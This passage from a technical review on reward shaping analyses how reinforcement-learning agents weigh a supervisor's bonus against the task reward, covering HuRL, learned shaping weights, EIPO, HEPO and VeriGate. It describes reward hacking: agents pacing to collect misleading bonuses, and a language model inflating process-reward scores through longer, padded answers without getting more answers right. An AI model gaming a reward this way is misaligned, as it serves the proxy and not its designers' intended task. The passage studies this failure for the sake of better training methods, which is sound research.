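| No locked door | 69%, then 77% | 76%, then 89% | 93%, then 98% | 100%, then 100% |
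| One locked door | 54%, then 55% | 65%, then 74% | 89%, then 97% | 98%, then 98% |
| Two locked doors | 58%, then 66% | 60%, then 66% | 90%, then 96% | 99%, then 99% |

The fitted scores were usually more accurate than the answers they were fitted to, probably because the network averages over similar states, which cancels some of the random errors.

With one answer per pair from GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B, agents trained on score differences usually learned faster in the grid worlds than agents rewarded with the scores themselves. With Mixtral and Llama-3 8B, neither method solved the tasks with locked doors. On three simulated robot tasks, the two methods performed similarly in most cases, but using the scores directly worked better for a hopping robot when the rankings came from the weaker models. Lin and colleagues had asked the models to compare the robot's speed in the two states, and they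 suspect that the weaker models' rankings rewarded it for going faster instead of simply moving forward.

Asking the same question several times helped. In a test with artificial random errors, rankings that were 60% accurate gave zero return with one answer per pair and a nearly optimal return with ten. A majority of ten independent answers, with ties broken at random, would be right about 73% of the time. A real language model is likely to repeat some of its mistakes, so extra answers should help it less. Even so, with five answers per pair from Mixtral, score differences gave the fastest learning and the highest rewards in all four tasks tested.

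These results do not test the theorem of Ng and colleagues, because the reward leaves out γ and there is no task reward for it to preserve. In the dead-end example, entering would earn 10 and leaving would cost 10 one step later, which counts as 9. Going in and out for ever would be worth about 5.3, and staying inside would be worth 10. In an endless task, the discounted total of the differences is

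(1 − γ) × (discounted total of the scores) − σ(starting state)

so the best policy is the same as if the scores themselves were the reward. A state that the language model consistently overrates can therefore become the agent's goal.

Score differences still have an advantage in tasks that end. An agent next to the goal might be in a cell with a score of 0.9, while reaching the goal, which has a score of 1, ends the episode. With direct scores and γ at 0.9, waiting forever earns 9 and finishing earns 1. With score differences, waiting earns 0 and finishing earns 0.1. This probably explains why direct scores worked only with a carefully chosen penalty for each step, while score differences worked with a wide range of penalties.

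Lin and colleagues left out the task reward so that the method would also work in environments that don't provide one. If there is one, a designer could add it, restore γ and set the final potentials to zero. The language model's mistakes would then slow the agent's learning without changing which policy is best.

Bahrpeyma mentions a related 2026 method in which Müller and Kudenko use models that process both images and text to update a potential from preferences between whole attempts. In other recent systems, a language model writes the reward program and revises it using the training results. If that program replaces the task reward, potential-based shaping does not protect against the program's errors.

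## Letting the environment's reward overrule the supervisor

Potential-based shaping keeps the best policy unchanged by restricting the form of the bonus. A designer can also accept a bonus of any form and use the task reward to set its weight. For the robot that paced the corridor, the task reward contained the evidence needed to set that weight.

### When a misleading bonus outweighs the goal

In the usual arrangement the agent trains on r + λF, with a weight λ that the designer fixes in advance. A misleading bonus changes the best policy once λ exceeds

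λ* = (task return given up) / (extra bonus return gained)

With γ at 0.9, the pacing robot in the five-cell corridor gives up 0.9 and gains about 5.26 in bonuses, so the threshold is 0.171.

That threshold depends heavily on the task. In the 101-cell corridor, the goal is 50 steps from the middle and is worth only 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006. Walking left for 49 steps, with a bonus for each, and then pacing is worth almost 10λ. The threshold therefore drops to about 0.0006, about 300 times lower, and a λ that small would also shrink the bonuses from a good rule to almost nothing. To choose λ safely, the designer would have to know how far away the goal is and how wrong the supervisor is.

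Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, cause the same difficulty. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, give the example of an agent that follows a corridor of unfamiliar cells and misses the task rewards nearby. In their experiments on Atari games, such a bonus greatly improved scores in *Montezuma's Revenge* but lowered them in *James Bond*. The best λ can also change during training, since exploration is more useful before the agent has found any reward.

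A fixed weight can still work well. In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) asked people to label states and actions in recorded games as good or bad, trained a network on the labels, and added its output to the game's reward with weights of 0.1 for states and 0.2 for actions. The agent averaged 187 points in *Bowling*, 21.4% more than a human expert, and matched the expert in *Skiing*. Early in training, when the network had seen few labels, the agent could get stuck in cycles, so Xiao and colleagues had to add a penalty for steps that barely changed the screen. An earlier method that ignored the game's reward and used only human feedback had averaged about 180 in *Bowling*, so most of the agent's score in that game probably came from the feedback.

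### Fading the supervisor out

One alternative is to start with strong guidance and withdraw it. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, call their version HuRL. It uses a heuristic h(s), which is a guess at the return the agent can still earn from state s. The agent trains with

reward = r + (1 − μ)γ · h(next state)
discount factor = μγ

At μ = 0 the agent looks one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that. At μ = 1 the heuristic has no effect and the agent trains on the original task. The designer raises μ as training proceeds.

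Suppose the heuristic wrongly rates the cell beside the stairwell at 1 and every other cell at 0. From the middle of the corridor, walking to the goal is worth 0.9μ, and pacing in and out of the overrated cell is worth 0.9(1 − μ) / (1 − 0.81μ²). At μ = 0.5, pacing is worth more (0.56 against 0.45). At μ = 0.7, walking to the goal is worth more (0.63 against 0.45). The best policy switches from pacing to walking to the goal at about μ = 0.58, so the mistake does no lasting harm if μ passes that point while the robot is still exploring.

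A low μ helps because an agent that looks only a few steps ahead has less to learn. Cheng and colleagues split the agent's shortfall into bias, which comes from solving an altered problem, and regret, which comes from solving that problem imperfectly. Raising μ reduces the bias but makes the regret harder to reduce with limited experience.

They illustrated this on a chain of ten cells with two heuristics, one based on the returns of a random policy and the other on those of a short-sighted policy. The random policy earned less than the short-sighted one from the starting cell, but its returns rose and fell along the chain as the best policy's did. With the random policy's heuristic, HuRL found the best policy even at a μ of 0.5 or less. With the short-sighted policy's heuristic, it failed at 0.5, and theory guarantees success only as μ approaches 1.

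In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach a point and received no reward for getting closer, HuRL learned much faster than ordinary training or potential-based shaping, both of which did poorly. HuRL also sped up learning in four tasks with frequent rewards, though only slightly in one. In another, which involved a swimming robot, the agent may have settled on a worse policy.

The experiments give less support to the fading itself. Cheng and colleagues tuned the schedule separately for each task, and the best one for a hopping robot kept μ close to 0.95 throughout. Raising it above 0.98 lowered performance. The heuristic therefore kept some influence to the end, which did no harm there because it came from data on reasonably good policies. If the heuristic were bad, the designer would need to raise μ all the way to 1, but the schedule includes no check for a bad heuristic.

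### Learning how much weight the advice deserves

*Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses the task reward to set the weight on the shaping reward. The agent trains on r + z(s, a)F(s, a), where r is the task reward, F is the shaping reward, and z is a learned weight that can differ between states and actions. In this bilevel optimisation, the inner problem is to train the policy to maximise the weighted sum, and the outer problem is to adjust z so that the resulting policy earns more task reward.

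A single decision is enough to show how the outer adjustment works. Let p be the probability of stepping right, r_R and r_L the task rewards for stepping right and left, and F_R and F_L the bonuses. A policy-gradient update moves the log-odds of stepping right in proportion to

p(1 − p) · [(r_R − r_L) + z(F_R − F_L)]

A small increase in z therefore moves the log-odds in proportion to F_R − F_L. A small increase in the log-odds in turn raises the expected task reward in proportion to r_R − r_L. Multiplying the two gives the direction in which z should move:

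change in z ∝ (r_R − r_L) · (F_R − F_L)

z rises when the task reward and the supervisor favour the same step, and falls when they favour opposite steps. With the faulty corridor rule, stepping left earns the bonus but stepping right leads to more task reward, so z falls. Once z is negative, the bonus for stepping left becomes a penalty, so a supervisor that is reliably wrong starts to help the agent.

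Hu and colleagues tested this on a version of CartPole in which episodes last at most 200 steps and the only task reward is −1 when the pole falls. They added a harmful bonus that penalised the agent for straightening the pole. Adding it at full weight kept scores low throughout training. So did the method for turning advice into a potential, which Behboudian and colleagues later showed to be a flawed method. Agents that learned how to weight the bonus came to give it a negative weight. When the agent could choose any amount of force, two of the three weight-learning algorithms kept the pole up for about 180 steps, close to the result without any bonus, and the third managed about 130. With a fixed set of actions, the same two did better than an agent without the bonus.

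They then kept the learned weights and trained new policies from scratch. These policies learned faster and performed better at the end of training than policies trained without a bonus, which is good evidence that the harmful signal had become useful. However, the agent had already needed the first run to learn those weights.

Random bonuses between −1 and 1 were harder to recover from. With a fixed set of actions, all three algorithms reached about 150 steps, compared with about 170 for training without a bonus. Because a random bonus has no consistent error that a negative weight could reverse, the algorithm can at best ignore it.

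When the bonus was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, the agent learned faster with a single weight for the whole task than with separate weights. Separate weights did better when the bonus was helpful for a pole leaning right but harmful for one leaning left. The case of the trainer with the mirrored camera involved the same choice between one estimate and many.

### Requiring a minimum task return

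A designer can also specify how much task reward the agent must earn. Chen and colleagues' method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO), trains a policy on the task reward plus an exploration bonus, and requires it to earn as much task reward as the best policy trained without the bonus. Nobody knows that best return in advance, so EIPO estimates it from the return of a second policy trained on the task reward alone. When the main policy falls behind this estimate, the algorithm gives the task reward more weight. EIPO matched the better of the two simpler approaches in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *James Bond*, and Chen and colleagues report consistent gains across 61 Atari games.

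In many robot tasks, a policy trained on the task reward alone learns almost nothing, so matching it means little. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, therefore compare the agent with a policy trained only on the supervisor's rewards. They call the method heuristic-enhanced policy optimisation (HEPO). Write J for a policy's task return, H for its return from the supervisor, π for the agent's policy and π_H for the comparison policy. The problem is then

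maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to add it to the objective with a multiplier α, which cannot be negative:

L = J(π) + H(π) + α · [J(π) − J(π_H)]

The policy maximises L while α moves to minimise it. For the policy, J(π_H) is a constant, so maximising L means maximising (1 + α)J(π) + H(π). This is ordinary reinforcement learning in which each step's task reward counts 1 + α times. For the multiplier, the slope of L is J(π) − J(π_H), so a downhill step of size η gives

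α ← max(0, α − η · [J(π) − J(π_H)])

The table follows four updates with η = 1 and a comparison policy whose task return stays at 0.6.

| Update | Agent's task return | Lead over the comparison policy | New α | New weight on the task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.65 | +0.05 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.15 | 1.15 |

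The task reward gains weight while the agent is behind, and the supervisor regains some influence once the agent is ahead. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so HEPO is equivalent to a mix with λ = 1 / (1 + α). In this example, λ falls from 1 to 0.77 and then recovers to 0.87. If the agent stays ahead long enough, α returns to zero and the agent trains on the plain sum of the two rewards.

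Lee and colleagues use a step size of 0.01 and smooth the measured lead by taking the median of the last eight estimates. Each policy collects half the experience and both learn from all of it, so HEPO needs no more experience than ordinary training.

### What HEPO gained on robot tasks

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, such as walking and manipulating objects with two hands, using the benchmarks' own carefully engineered reward functions. A HEPO run had a 62% chance of earning more task reward than a run trained on the engineered reward alone, and the confidence interval excluded 50%. A fixed mix with λ = 1 did slightly worse than the engineered reward alone. EIPO and HuRL did better than training on the task reward alone but did not beat the engineered reward.

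A second experiment used cruder supervisors. Twelve graduate students each wrote a reward function for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. Scores are scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is a policy trained on the benchmark's own reward function.

| Training method | Average score | Chance of beating the students' rewards alone |
|---|---|---|
| Students' rewards alone | 0.44 | – |
| HEPO | 0.94 | 73% |
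| HuRL | 0.00 | 33% |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 22% |

HEPO was clearly better with nine of the twelve functions. In two of the twelve, the student had given the distance term the wrong sign, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. The overall score is weak evidence of how HEPO did with those two, because it leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. The two functions supply only a sixth of the runs, so HEPO could have failed with both and still averaged 0.94.

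The guarantee for potential-based shaping covers only which policy is best, not whether an agent finds it. The method's poor result therefore doesn't show that the guarantee rarely holds in practice, although Lee and colleagues take it as a sign of this. The comparison also put the older methods at a disadvantage by using the students' step-by-step rewards as potentials and as HuRL's heuristic. Both methods work best with an estimate of long-term return, which the students had not been asked to write. On the arm-reaching task for which Cheng and colleagues had designed a suitable heuristic, HuRL and HEPO performed equally well, although HEPO's settings had not been tuned for that task.

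### When the comparison policy is poor

HEPO is not guaranteed to find the best policy, and it protects the agent only if a policy trained on the supervisor's rewards alone does reasonably well at the task. In the corridor with the faulty rule, a robot trained that way paces forever and has a task return of zero. Every policy satisfies the resulting constraint, J(π) ≥ 0, so α never rises above zero and the bonus keeps its full weight. HEPO's robot therefore paces too, because pacing is worth 5.26 and walking to the goal only 0.9.

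EIPO would solve this case. Its comparison policy ignores the bonus, finds the goal and earns 0.9, so α keeps rising while the main policy paces. Once α passes 4.85, the goal is worth more than 5.26 and the robot walks to it. This is the same threshold as before, since 1 / 5.85 is 0.171. But when Lee and colleagues gave HEPO a task-only comparison policy on three robot tasks, it did notably worse, sometimes worse than with the supervisor's rewards alone. The choice of comparison policy depends on whether the designer expects the agent to find the task reward without help.

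HEPO's results depended on the supervisor in the same way with the students' reward functions. It improved on the functions it received, but it still scored higher with better ones. Across the twelve functions, its score had a correlation of 0.9 with the score from training on the function alone.

Training a second policy also takes memory. Lee and colleagues warn that this may prevent the use of HEPO with large language models.

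### Process rewards beside a final-answer reward

A similar choice arises when a language model is trained with a verifier. The verifier's verdict on the final answer serves as the task reward, and a process reward model can add guidance by scoring each step. The simplest way to use the step scores is to multiply them together and train on the product instead of the verdict. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) compared this with several ways of combining the two signals. The table shows the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on competition mathematics.

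| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| Product of step scores only | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| Verifier, with the product used when every attempt fails | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% |
| Separate step scores only | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

When the product was the whole reward, accuracy fell far below the verifier-only result. In a separate run on hard problems, the process score rose quickly while the share of correct answers barely changed. Wrong answers with high process scores tended to be longer, with more steps and certain recurring stylistic words. Gupta and Joshi cite a related study in which 43% of the reward gained by training against a process reward model disappeared when researchers rephrased the answers.

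The model with 7 billion parameters scored almost as well on GSM8K with the product of step scores (92.0%) as with the verifier (92.3%). Its size may not be the only reason it lost so little accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues trained small added components instead of changing all the model's weights, which may have limited how far it could drift.

VeriGate uses the process reward model only when every answer to a question fails. The model being trained answers each question eight times. If some answers pass and others fail, VeriGate applies ordinary GRPO to the verifier's pass/fail results. If all eight pass, it does nothing. If all eight fail, GRPO would give every answer an advantage of zero, so VeriGate uses the process reward model's step scores instead. Groups with no passing answer are common, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all eight attempts with probability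 0.95⁸, or 66%. After one pass through the competition problems, the smaller model still earned no reward on 39.9% of them.

VeriGate turns step scores into advantages by first giving each step the sum of its own score and all later scores in that answer. It then subtracts the mean of these sums over all the steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation.

| Step | Answer A: score, sum, advantage | Answer B: score, sum, advantage |
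|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 1.8, +1.70 | 0.9, 1.2, +0.74 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.9, +0.26 | 0.2, 0.3, −0.69 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.1, −1.01 | 0.1, 0.1, −1.01 |

The first steps have the same score, but A's gets more credit because a better step follows it. So training encourages A's promising start even though A's final answer is wrong.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the sums for a question, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. But adding a constant to every step's score does change them. With three steps, adding 0.1 to each score raises the sum for the first step by 0.3 and the sum for the last by only 0.1. Adding a filler step with a high score also raises the sums for all the steps before it, which could reward padding.

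Most of the recovery in the accuracy table came from the gate. Adding it to the crude product raised GSM8K accuracy from 31.2% to 71.0%, and the finer treatment of steps added about one more point. Agrawal and colleagues had less success with a fixed mix, which added the verifier's verdict to every step's score on all questions. Increasing the verdict's weight brought no consistent improvement.

Even the crude product was useful for training on problems that the smaller model had failed after ordinary training. Training on only these problems gave MATH-500 scores of 36.4% with the product, 35.0% with VeriGate and 20.0% with the verifier. The process reward model is therefore useful where the verifier gives no signal, although it does harm when it replaces the verifier everywhere.

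VeriGate's gains on the larger model were small. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 62.3% on MATH-500 and did not change on GSM8K. On AIME 2024, it rose from 6.7% to 10.0%, which is one more correct answer out of 30 problems.

### When the agent cannot recover

All these methods need the agent to earn some task reward. If it never does, r_R − r_L is zero in Hu and colleagues' rule, and the weight on the bonus doesn't change. HEPO's two policies both have a task return of zero, so α doesn't change either. HuRL's heuristic fades on schedule and leaves the agent with the original sparse reward. In the 101-cell corridor, a coin-tossing robot that starts beside the stairwell needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of reaching the goal once. A robot that has learned to walk away from the goal needs far more, so the supervisor's mistake also keeps the agent from the evidence that would correct that mistake.

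VeriGate relies on the process reward model in exactly these cases. When the model being trained gets a question wrong on every attempt, the verifier's verdicts cannot contradict the step scores. If the step scores encourage a bad habit, the verifier can penalise it only on other questions, where the habit leads to wrong answers and other attempts succeed.

A wrong task reward causes a different failure, in which the agent overrules a supervisor that was right. In the boat race, the game gave points for circling in the lagoon. If a human trainer had disapproved of the circling, following the trainer would have lowered the score, so Hu and colleagues' method would have reduced the trainer's weight, perhaps below zero.

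Both false acceptances and false rejections by the verifier affect VeriGate. If all eight answers are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and VeriGate ignores the step scores. If the answer key is wrong and the verifier rejects eight right answers, VeriGate uses the step scores instead, which may well do better than the key. But as soon as one attempt matches the wrong key, VeriGate returns to the verifier's reward, which reinforces the mistake. Gupta and Joshi note that this kind of gating does not correct the errors of the final-answer verifier.

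The task reward can also come too late, after the agent has almost stopped trying the correct action. Suppose stepping right earns 1, stepping left earns 0, and the supervisor no longer has any influence. Under an exact policy gradient, the log-odds of stepping right grow at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of stepping right. An agent that steps right 0.1% of the time therefore takes about 76 times as long to reach even odds as one that steps right 10% of the time. Advise, which combines a trainer's labels with the agent's own experience, has the same limitation, because experience can outweigh a label only if the agent still tries the disputed action.

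Some random exploration throughout training helps in short tasks. If one step in ten is random and half of the random steps go right, a robot that would otherwise always step left has a 1 in 400 chance of taking the two steps from the middle cell to the goal. In the 101-cell corridor, the robot would need to take 50 more steps right than left, which would almost never happen by chance.
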